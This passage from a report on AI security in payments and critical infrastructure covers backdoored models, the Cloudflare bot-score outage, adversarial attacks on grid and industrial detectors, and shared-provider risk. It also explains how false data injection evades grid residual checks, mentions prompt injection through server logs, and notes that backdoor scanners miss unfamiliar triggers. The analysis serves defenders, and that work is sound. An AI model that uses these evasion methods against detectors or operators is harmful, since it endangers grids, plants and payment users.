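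| AI bill of materials | Which models, datasets and libraries the supplier says it used | Whether the list is complete and the items are safe |
| Backdoor scan | Whether the model shows the patterns the scanner looks for | Unfamiliar triggers and behaviours |
| Acceptance test | How the system behaves on the inputs tested | Behaviour that needs an untested trigger or starts later |
| Contract rights | What the supplier has promised and, with audit rights, some of what it does | An attack the supplier has not noticed |

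The October release of LiteLLM had a valid signature because the official pipeline had produced it. Signing still stops an attacker from swapping a file on a download site. It could also have exposed the March packages, which the attackers uploaded directly, if customers had required a signature from LiteLLM's build system.

A bill of materials is most useful after an attack. A firm with an accurate one could have found every system running LiteLLM 1.107.0 within minutes and started replacing credentials, instead of searching its servers while the attacker tried the stolen keys.

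Acceptance tests are good at finding ordinary faults but very bad at finding secret triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and a million random tests would have about a one in a million chance of including the right one. Backdoor scanners are meant to narrow the search by looking for signs of hidden behaviour, but specialised defences mostly failed against Tajalli and colleagues' backdoors, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe.

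Since none of these checks can rule out tampering, the firm also needs to limit what a compromised component can do. A server that can connect only to approved addresses would have had trouble sending keys to the October attacker. Credentials that expire within an hour would have been much less useful by the time the attacker tried them. A refund assistant with a backdoor can do only modest damage if separate software checks the card and amount for each refund.

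### When a vendor discloses little

Banks often cannot inspect the AI they buy because a vendor may not disclose its training data, the details of its model, or how it uses the bank's own data. The bank is still accountable for the results. The Financial Stability Board describes international banks that review purchased AI the same way they review their own, with extra steps when they have less information about it.

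Buyers begin by asking the vendor for a standard disclosure, often called an AI card, with more detail for riskier uses. If the answers are incomplete, buyers may ask for an outside assessment, run additional tests, or require the vendor to cover certain losses. These measures are not equally useful against tampering. A promise to cover losses pays for damage but doesn't prevent it, and an outside assessment may examine the vendor's procedures without testing the model itself. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, concerns how a company manages AI.

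The banks also distinguish between fully open and open-weights models, both of which may be called "open source". With a fully open model, a bank can examine the training code and perhaps the data. It can run and test an open-weights model, but may know little about how the developer trained it. This difference matters more than the price or the licence when a bank is trying to find a backdoor.

Where doubts remain, the Financial Stability Board suggests limiting the product to low-risk uses at first and supervising it more closely. The processor could let the assistant draft replies to customers for a few months before allowing it to propose refunds. This would give staff time to find ordinary errors. But an attacker could wait until the assistant had more authority, so the limits on refunds should stay in place after the trial. If no control reduces the risk enough, the bank can decide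 not to use the product.

A bank's contract with a supplier can require notice of model changes and give the bank the right to audit. A small payment firm may struggle to get such terms from a large AI provider. The Financial Stability Board mentions pooled audits as one option, in which several customers share the cost of examining the same supplier.

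## AI in the networks and industrial systems that payments depend on

A payment firm can lose service because of AI it didn't choose, even if it vets every model it buys. Its checkout page may sit behind another company's bot filter, its servers depend on a data centre's cooling, and the data centre depends on the power grid. Some AI in these systems filters or directs digital traffic. Other models advise on or control physical equipment through operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control machines such as pumps, transformers and chillers.

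### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a content delivery network and security services for websites. A machine-learning model gives each request a bot score, much as Stripe's model scores payments, and customers decide which scores to block. The model uses a feature file, which lists the traits it considers. In 2025, Cloudflare's systems produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so the model could keep up with new bots.

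On 18 November, a faulty feature file stopped much of Cloudflare's traffic worldwide. This was an accident, and Cloudflare (2025) reported that no cyber attack or malicious activity played any part. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) also placed the errors at the bot-detection step. Cloudflare gives this sequence, in UTC:

1. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions in a database so that users could see details of more tables.
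2. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database to look in. After the change, it returned duplicate entries.
3. The traffic software accepted at most 200 features, because it reserved memory for them in advance. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200.
4. The software had no way to handle this error, so it crashed. By 11:28, visitors to customers' websites were getting error pages.
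5. At 14:24, engineers stopped the system from producing new files, and then they restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

According to Cloudflare's summary, the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the number of entries must have more than doubled.

Cloudflare's engineers lost time because the failure looked like an attack. They were updating the database gradually, so good and bad files alternated at first, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that had also failed.

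Testing the model's accuracy would not have prevented the outage, because the fault was in a file that the traffic software trusted. An intruder able to edit such a file could cause the same failure on purpose. A file of normal size with a few altered features might do damage for longer, because it could distort the scores without crashing anything.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software at the time. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also turned away many real visitors. For an online shop, losing those visitors could be as costly as showing an error page, and harder to notice.

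On 5 December, a change to a security tool caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that both outages began with a change that reached the whole network within seconds, whereas new software went out in stages. The weakness was therefore not specific to AI, but a model that needs new data every few minutes gives a company many more chances to send out a bad file.

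By May 2026, Cloudflare had begun releasing most configuration changes in stages and automatically reversing them if errors appeared. If the bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the old one. If no old file is available, the network lets traffic through. This keeps shops open but gives criminals a reason to make the filter fail, for example before testing stolen cards. Merchants can reduce that danger by limiting payment attempts themselves.

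### Models that watch and manage networks

Intrusion detection models scan network traffic for signs of attack. Like fraud models, they are vulnerable to evasion, and Dyrmishi and colleagues include them among the tabular models that researchers have attacked. They can also miss an undisguised attack if the data they receive contains no evidence of it.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) describes a random forest for detecting attacks in recorded traffic that used IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with electrical substations. The model used only message headers, which show the devices involved, the timing and the type of message. The researchers divided the traffic into two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks.

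| Attack | What the attacker does | Attack windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| Report block | Stops reports from getting through | 98% |
| Replay | Sends old messages again | 87% |
| Man in the middle | Alters messages in transit | 35% |
| Masquerade | Poses as a legitimate device | 32% |
| Value change | Alters a reported value | 11% |

A false reading changes the body of a message but not its header. A more powerful model would not help without other data. The detector also flagged 2.4% of normal windows, or about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

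The same study shows how testing can exaggerate a detector's accuracy. The researchers divided another set of recorded grid data into half-second windows. Neighbouring windows are very similar, so shuffling them before splitting them into training and test sets puts near copies of the test windows in the training data. With shuffling, the detector scored 0.96 on macro-F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.88 when it was trained only on earlier windows and tested on later ones.

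Small deliberate changes to the detector's network and physical inputs cut the score to 0.34, and adversarial training raised it to 0.55. These are worst-case figures because the researchers edited the model's inputs directly, without checking whether a real attacker could produce the edited inputs.

Cloud and telecom operators can use models to predict demand, add servers or steer traffic around congestion. Outsiders generate much of the data these models use, so an attacker could send a burst of requests until the model added servers, stop until it removed them, and then repeat the cycle. The operator would pay for idle machines and might be short of capacity when the next burst arrived. Fixed minimum and maximum capacities would limit both problems.

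A language model that diagnoses faults from server logs is exposed to prompt injection because logs contain text that visitors supply, such as the name of their browser. An operator can let the model suggest a restart or a new traffic route but require an engineer to approve it.

### False data injection

A power grid's control centre receives many readings, some of them noisy or wrong. It uses state estimation to work out the most likely condition of the grid. The simplest version uses the equation

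z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings and x is the state of the grid, which consists of the voltage angle at each connection point. The matrix H describes how the grid's layout turns that state into readings, and e is measurement noise. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the estimate cannot explain. A large residual suggests a faulty meter.

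An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c can add a = Hc to the readings. The best fit then moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

False data injection does not change the value that the standard check examines, so the check does not detect the attack. Hoque and colleagues credit Liu, Ning and Reiter with formalising the method.

Suppose three identical lines connect substations A, B and C. Under the simplified equation, the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C.

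| Readings (megawatts) | A to B | B to C | A to C | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Attacker changes one meter | 30 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Attacker changes two meters | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

In the last row, the operator wrongly believes that the line from A to C is carrying 70 megawatts and may reroute power for no reason. An attacker could also lower the readings to hide a real overload. If the operator secured any two of the three meters, the attacker could change only one, and the check would work again.

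The attacker also has to know H. In simulations, Hoque and colleagues found that attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch because their changes were large and inconsistent. Control centres also use a nonlinear model of alternating current, which usually exposes attacks designed with the simple equation. But an attacker with full knowledge of that model shifted one angle by 4 degrees without triggering the standard checks.

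### Learned detectors on simulated grids

Because the residual check can fail, researchers have trained models to detect subtler signs of false data. Methods for fooling image classifiers may not work on these detectors, according to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), because altered readings must also obey the physical laws of the grid. Attackers on payment systems are similarly limited to valid changes.

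Hoque and colleagues ran such a search on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. Their program tried different values of c and kept those that a random forest scored as least suspicious. The detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a version where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the false readings. Adversarial training raised this to 53% but made the detector slightly worse on ordinary data.

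*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with much less information. The simulated grid had 300 connection points, 87 of them with sensors, and used a year of real demand data from the American grid operator PJM. The attacker controlled between 9 and 87 sensors and had no map of the grid. A generative model learned from those sensors' past readings how power and voltage normally change together, then produced false readings that roughly preserved that relationship.

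On average, these readings evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time, compared with 57% for the next-best attack. They evaded the standard residual check 83% of the time. The resulting errors in estimated demand at individual locations added up to 22% of total demand. Such errors could lead to poor decisions about which power stations to run, but the study did not simulate a blackout.

Detectors that also checked whether readings were consistent with the laws of physics did far better against most attacks. The best one missed 11% of attacks on average across all eight attack methods, but it missed 74% of those from the new method, even though its training data included examples of that method.

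Each result covers one hour of readings, so a long attack is harder to hide. If the hours were independent, which they probably are not in practice, an attack with an 84% chance of evading detection each hour would go undetected for ten hours less than one time in five. A detector set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal hours would raise about one a day, so an operator could not treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

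An attacker can also introduce the false data gradually. Hoque and colleagues compared two ways to detect this, each set to give false alarms about 5% of the time. One looked for sudden changes in the estimated state. The other learned which combinations of voltage angles are normal, so it could flag an unusual one however slowly it developed.

| Simulated grid | Change in angle per step | Caught by sudden-change test | Caught by combination test |
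|---|---|---|---|
| 14 connection points | 0.05° | 60% | 100% |
| 14 connection points | 0.02° | 10% | 100% |
| 118 connection points | 0.05° | 82% | 100% |
| 118 connection points | 0.02° | 14% | 48% |

The combination test is clearly better against slow attacks, but the fall to 48% suggests that results from a very small grid may not hold for a large one. An attacker who changed many angles together could also imitate a normal combination.

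### Learned controllers for voltage and cooling

False data can make an AI controller cause damage directly, rather than just fail to raise an alarm as a detector would. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested a reinforcement-learning program that sets batteries, solar inverters and other devices once an hour to keep voltages within 5% of normal. The test used a simulated local grid and an attacker who had full knowledge of the program and could change the voltage readings it received by up to 10% of normal voltage.

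Over 50 simulated days, the stronger of two attacks raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437. The simpler attack made larger changes to most readings but caused only 3,000 violations, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. After adversarial training with the stronger attack, the controller had no violations under either attack. After training with the simpler attack, it still had 257 under the stronger one.

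After this training, the controller also performed slightly better when it was not under attack, unlike the fraud models tested at Feedzai. But the test attacks had the same size limit as the training attacks, so a larger or different attack could still succeed despite the zero result.

Data-centre cooling raises similar concerns. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) reports that cooling accounts for 7% to 30% of a data centre's energy demand, so operators have a strong reason to optimise it. The study tested whether learned controllers could save electricity in a simulated building while keeping the temperature between 18 and 27°C, but it did not test an attack.

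An attacker who sent falsely low temperature readings to a data center's AI cooling controller might cause it to reduce cooling until servers shut down. Conventional thermostats can be fooled in the same way. But *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that standard reinforcement-learning programs lack the safety guarantees that critical cooling plants need, and may have to try unsafe settings to learn. A separate temperature sensor that turns on full cooling when the room gets too hot, regardless of the model's output, would protect against both problems.

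### Evidence from a real water plant

Much research on industrial attacks uses data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore with 51 sensors and actuators. Researchers ran it normally for seven days and then attacked it 36 times over four days. In this kind of plant, an attacker who falsely raises a tank's level reading can make a pump run until the tank is empty and the pump burns out.

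Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, altered SWaT attack records to create 112,480 adversarial examples. A detector trained on these examples and on normal data classified the original attack dataset with 95% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 88% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 88% accurate. The adversarial examples were also made from records in the test dataset.

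Many industrial detectors learn only from normal operation, so an attack record left in the training data teaches them that the attack is normal. Unreported thefts can affect fraud models in much the same way. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) used the SWaT data to test 11 detectors against this kind of data poisoning, adding attack records equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal data.

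Performance degraded most in detectors that judge a record by its distance from its neighbours, while several simpler methods stayed fairly stable. Performance on clean data did not predict which detectors would remain stable. Adding small random errors to normal records did comparatively little harm. Alarm thresholds were set using clean data, which an operator with compromised records might not have.

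Both studies used recordings from real equipment, but neither attacked a machine-learning detector while the plant was running. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes two other testbeds that could support such work: WADI, a water-distribution network, and HAI, which combines power generation and water treatment with simulated components.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, Australia's cyber agency and partners in five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice to infrastructure operators. It uses the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial systems into layers, to show where AI might appear.

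| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Finding early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

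The guidance has four principles:

- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn its particular risks, train staff, and check that suppliers have designed systems securely.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** They should first ask whether an established technology would do the job, then examine data security and vendors' access.
- **Establish governance and assurance.** They should assign responsibility and test systems away from live equipment.
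- **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** They should monitor the AI and plan for its failure.

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. A person could review each action of a voltage controller that acts once an hour, but not of one that acts many times a second. A reviewer who sees the same false readings as the model may approve the wrong action. The guidance therefore recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

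It also recommends sending data out of the industrial network without giving the AI a permanent route back in. An intruder who took over a maintenance model in the cloud would then have no direct path to the equipment. This arrangement suits models that only give advice, but a controller needs some way to send commands. The arrangement does not stop false data injection, because false readings leave the plant along with the genuine ones.

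If the AI fails or its performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The safe state depends on the equipment. A cooling system might run at full power, while a voltage controller might return to fixed settings. Manual control requires operators who still know how to run the equipment themselves, and CISA warns that relying on AI can erode those skills.

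The guidance notes that many plants use older equipment without standard data formats or enough computing power, so operators may have to redesign parts of the system before they can add AI safely. They may also have to pay for more hardware, software and security. In a fictional example, an operator considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The operator should compare those savings with the cost of securing and maintaining the system, and a simpler monitoring tool may be the better choice.

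## Shared providers and failures that spread

The Cloudflare outage hit many unrelated businesses at once because they depended on the same supplier, a danger known as concentration risk. AI adds to this risk because few companies can afford to build the largest models, so many firms share them. An attacker who finds a weakness in a shared model can use it against every firm that runs it.

### How one fault becomes many

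Suppose 20 banks buy the same fraud model. A payment that gets past the model at one bank has a good chance of getting past it at the others, although each bank has its own threshold and customer records. A thief can also spread trial and error across the banks. In the FRAUD-RLA experiment, 300 attempts were enough to defeat the neural network. Split among 20 banks, that would be only 15 attempts at each, which the bank could easily mistake for ordinary fraud.

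Banks with different models may still share a cloud provider, whose failure would stop all the models at once. The banks may also buy the same data, such as a list of devices that criminals have used. Anyone who gets a false entry onto that list could make every subscriber decline the same honest customer.

Banks can also fail together without a common supplier if they react to the same event in the same way. Suppose criminals use thousands of stolen cards at one travel site. Each bank's model raises its fraud scores for that site and starts declining genuine bookings. Customers try again with other cards, and these repeated attempts look like card testing, so the scores rise further. Every model is working as intended, but the site loses most of its sales, which may be what the criminals wanted. Something similar could happen in settlement if AI systems managing cash at several banks responded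 to late incoming payments by delaying outgoing ones.

### Twenty banks and one model

Suppose each of the 20 banks instead runs its own fraud model, which has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k models fail is

C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of 20. Adding the results for k = 5 to k = 20 gives about 1 in 730,000. If all the banks use one model with the same 1% chance of failure, all 20 fail together one day in 100.

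| Arrangement | Average failures per day | At least one bank fails | Five or more fail | All 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate models | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 730,000 | Almost never |
| Two models, ten banks each | 0.2 | 2% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared model | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The average is the same in every row, so a bank that looked only at its own record would see no difference. Sharing a model even reduces the number of days with any failure. But customers can use another bank's card when their own bank's model fails, unless all 20 fail at once.

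Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for many accidents but not for attacks, because a criminal who finds a method that works at one bank will try it at the others. Separate models help only if a method that works against one does not work against the others.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026) reported that 69% of survey respondents relied on OpenAI. The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 615 answered the question about models. The figures for AI vendors are calculated by subtraction.

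| Group | Answers | Use OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Fintechs | 198 | 85% |
| Traditional financial institutions | 144 | 64% |
| AI vendors | 143 | 70% |
| Regulators and central banks | 130 | 48% |
| All | 615 | 69% |

Respondents could name several providers, so "use" is more accurate than "rely on". Among them, 47% used Google's models and 32% used Anthropic's. The sample was self-selected and included a relatively high share of smaller institutions, so it is weak evidence about the largest banks. Contributors from the Bank for International Settlements write in the same report that five providers account for over 80% of the models in use. In the published counts, the five largest named providers have about 68% of all mentions.

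A bank counts as a user of OpenAI whether its staff draft memos with a chatbot or the model answers customers. Most of the leading uses in the survey were office work, with 79% of firms at least piloting AI for process automation and 75% for software engineering, compared with 57% for fraud detection. Firms often run their own fraud models inside the payment path, as Visa, Stripe and Ant do. If OpenAI's service stopped for a day, most card authorisations would probably continue, while programmers and support staff lost their AI tools. Over time, a shared coding model could also put the same flaw into many banks' payment software.

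Cloud computing is closer to the payment path. Amazon's cloud served 46% of the financial firms in the survey, Microsoft's 29% and Google's 24%. Some firms again used more than one provider, and only 14% used none. Amazon's cloud also served 55% of the AI vendors, so a bank can depend on it through a vendor without being its customer.

On 20 October 2026, a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted cloud services, according to Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026). Customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those reporting problems (King, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, 2026). Ingham's *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted Revolut's card payments. An AI model running in the same building would have been just as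 exposed, although no AI component caused the failure.

Regulators often lack the data to see such dependencies in advance. PYMNTS reports that only 24% of the authorities surveyed collected information on the industry's use of AI, and that 43% had no plans to start within two years.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's analysis

Shared software becomes more dangerous if attackers can find its flaws faster. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, makes this its main concern in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026). Its examples are Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with strong hacking abilities.

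The board cites a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average. A few months later, the newest models could complete every step.

Such models can find flaws that human experts have missed for years, and can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. They also shorten the time available for repairs. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. After publication, attackers used to need more time to build a working attack. The board reports that current models can shorten the whole sequence to much less than a day.

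Releasing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A bank that takes three days to test a patch could therefore be exposed for most of that time. Installing a patch without testing it is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages that cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

If many urgent flaws arrive together, staff may not have time to assess each one. The board also warns that banks rely on the same few AI, cloud and security providers and much of the same open-source code, so one flaw could expose many banks.

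| Concern | What it applies to | What it means for an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Faster discovery of flaws | All software | Attackers can find flaws in the libraries and servers that run the model |
| Less time to patch | All software | A patch can repair the server, but a model that misjudges payments may need retraining |
| Too many urgent flaws | All software | AI libraries compete with other systems for the same staff |
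| Few suppliers | AI, cloud, security services and open-source code | An attack on one model provider can reach many banks |
| Poor records of where AI is in use | AI | A bank may fail to isolate a component it does not know it has |

Only the last two rows treat AI as something attackers might target or banks might depend on. The rest of the analysis would apply equally to a bank that used no AI. The board acknowledges that data on real-world use of these models is limited, and its three scenarios are hypothetical. In one, attacks on small banks lead customers to move deposits to larger ones, which would increase concentration further.

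The board expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but organisations are already under pressure to patch quickly. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reports that in October security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline.

### What central banks have said since

The Bank of England took a similar position on the same day as the board. It said frontier AI would offer ways to improve cyber defence but also make attacks more sophisticated and damaging, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

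By November, the Bank of England was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that cyber and operational risks "have risen significantly" and that AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. It cites more sophisticated agents and progress in open-weight models. When the European board wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their strongest hacking models. Open-weight models weaken that protection because a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights from criminals after publishing them.

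In the same month, the European Central Bank warned that capable AI agents can increase the scale, speed and sophistication of attacks (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). Its president, Christine Lagarde, said AI-based cyberattacks were the only worry keeping her awake at night (Jones, 2026, *Une étude révèle que les banques centrales s'inquiètent des attaques*).

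### A day without payments

On 1 December 2026, the monetary-policy think tank OMFIF and the security-technology company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. Jones reports that 71% thought a 24-hour failure of private payment systems would have a critical or significant effect on financial stability. Only 8% said offline payments would be widely available. The other 92% were split evenly between those who said offline payments would not be available and those who said there would be only limited or proprietary schemes.

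These percentages fit 24 answers better than 25. On that count, 17 central banks feared a critical or significant effect, 2 had widely available offline payments, and the other 22 were split into two groups of 11. One more or one fewer answer would move a result by about four percentage points. The survey also records officials' judgements, not the results of outages. Giesecke+Devrient has an interest in the subject because it promotes central bank digital currencies, which the survey report suggests as an offline option.

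The claim that offline payment systems are scarce has independent support. Tronco notes that in 2024 Federal Reserve staff found no evidence of fully offline digital payment systems in production. Some services marketed as offline record a purchase without a connection but need one later to complete clearing and settlement.

Accepting offline payments is difficult because a shop cannot check whether the customer has already spent the same money elsewhere. Limiting offline purchases can contain the loss. If a card's chip allows five offline purchases of up to $50 each, the issuer risks at most $250 per card. This is enough for urgent purchases such as food or medicine, which existing schemes often cover.

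A ransomware attack on the American payment processor BridgePay in February 2026 left some merchants and local governments accepting only cash. *Cash saves the day* (2026), a Swiss National Bank working paper, argues that cash infrastructure improves resilience during a card outage. However, cash machines and delivery networks may not cope with a sudden rush, particularly where cash use has declined. *Denmark Readies Emergency Reserve Bank to Fight Cyberattacks* (O'Dwyer, 2026) reports that Denmark's central bank is developing a card-payment contingency system and a dormant emergency bank to keep critical payments moving during major cyberattacks.

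### Replacing a failed AI component

A bank that loses only its fraud model can keep processing payments with simple rules. Suppose it handles 100,000 card payments an hour, averaging $100, and 0.2% are fraudulent. As in the headphones example, blocking a genuine payment costs $20, and approving a fraudulent one costs the amount of the payment plus $20.

- Blocking everything costs 99,800 × $20, or about $2 million an hour.
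- Passing everything costs 200 × $120, or $24,000 an hour.

Passing everything remains cheaper until the share of fraud exceeds 20 / (20 + 120), or about 14%. A sensible bank would still limit the amount and number of payments on each card, because criminals who learned that the model was down would rush to take advantage of the outage. The limits should also differ between banks. If all of a vendor's client banks use its default fallback rules, a thief who learns them can exploit all those banks during the same outage.

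Manual review cannot handle this volume. If one person can review 20 payments an hour, the bank would need 5,000 reviewers. Reserving staff for large transfers makes more sense, since a delay of an hour may be acceptable there.

A second supplier can be a better backup than simple rules, but only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose each supplier fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days. If 30% of each supplier's failures come from a cloud service they both use, both fail on about 0.3% of days, so adding the second supplier makes a complete failure about three times less likely instead of 100 times. A second supplier also gives attackers another place to steal data from, and it may become overloaded if all the first supplier's customers switch at once.

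Joint exercises can reveal that several banks plan to use the same backup. *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents.

### Are large providers safer?

Large providers may be safer because many defence costs are fixed. The European board cites security tools, staff and dealings with regulators, and notes that these costs weigh most heavily on institutions with fewer resources. A large provider can spread the costs over thousands of customers and repair a flaw once for all of them. A small processor running its own model server would have to install the same repair itself, perhaps within hours.

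Large providers are more attractive targets because one successful attack can reach many firms. The faster the harm grows as more banks fail at once, the more reliable a shared provider must be for it to be a better choice than separate models. Suppose 20 banks could either share one provider or use separate models that each have a 1% chance of failure. If 20 simultaneous failures are 20 times as bad as one, the shared provider is better whenever its chance of failure is below 1%.

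But suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, because customers have fewer alternatives. The average harm per day from 20 separate models is then

20 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.2² = 0.238

For a shared model that fails with probability q, it is 20² × q, or 400q. The shared model is better only if q is below about 0.06%, which is about one-seventeenth of the failure probability of each bank's own model. A specialist provider might achieve that improvement over a small firm's poorly maintained server, but it is less likely to do so over a large bank with a good security team.

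A small processor can get much of the benefit by running its model with a large provider and keeping its fallback rules on separate equipment. It should regularly test switching to the fallback with the provider's connection turned off, because a fallback that still needs the provider to check a password will fail when the provider does.

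## Technical security standards for AI systems

Technical standards can help a payment firm decide which defences it needs and what to demand from its suppliers. Some AI security documents catalogue attacks, and others, called control sets, list protective measures. The payment industry also has a mandatory standard for card data, PCI DSS, which was not written with AI in mind.

### Catalogues of attacks

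The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). Each attack has a code that other documents can cite, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion.

The current edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* dates from March 2025 and covers predictive and generative AI, according to OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on AI agents and includes a new index of attacks on them, according to NIST's announcement (2026).

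MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, an online database of attacks on AI systems and mitigations, organised by what an attacker does at each step. OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes top-ten lists of risks. Its 2023 list for machine learning begins with input manipulation, which includes evasion. Its 2025 list for language-model applications begins with prompt injection, and its list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with hijacking of the agent's goals. A payment firm needs more than one of these lists, because the language-model list has no entry for evading a fraud model.

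All the catalogues are voluntary. They list attacks rather than requirements, so a firm cannot comply with them, but it can use them to check whether its plans overlook any attacks.

### NIST's two unfinished control sets

NIST is also writing two documents on protective measures, and it has renamed both. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile. Both projects still cover ordinary machine learning, and NIST has not changed the documents it had already issued.

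*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes, to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A firm that adopts the profile works through the framework's six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and decides which outcomes to prioritise. Both are voluntary, and the profile is "not meant to replace existing frameworks". Comments on the preliminary draft closed in January 2026, and NIST is still reviewing them, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*.

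NIST's control overlays for AI systems start from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls and guidance, adapted from a general baseline. The planned series covers predictive AI, generative AI, agents and AI developers.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which includes fraud models. Under its least-privilege control, organisations consider giving the training pipeline, the scoring service and the monitoring program separate identities, each with access only to the data it needs. An intruder who took over the scoring service could not then edit the training labels.

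Neither of the outline's two use cases involves payments. The closer one is a model that screens job applicants, because strangers write the CVs and the employer updates the model after interviews and hires, much as a bank retrains its model on strangers' payments. The outline also assumes that the organisation already applies NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems. A large bank's authorisation system might need stricter controls, and NIST intends to revisit this assumption.

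NIST planned to publish a full draft of the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, but in late October its project page still had only the January outline. The agency aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### ETSI's baseline requirements

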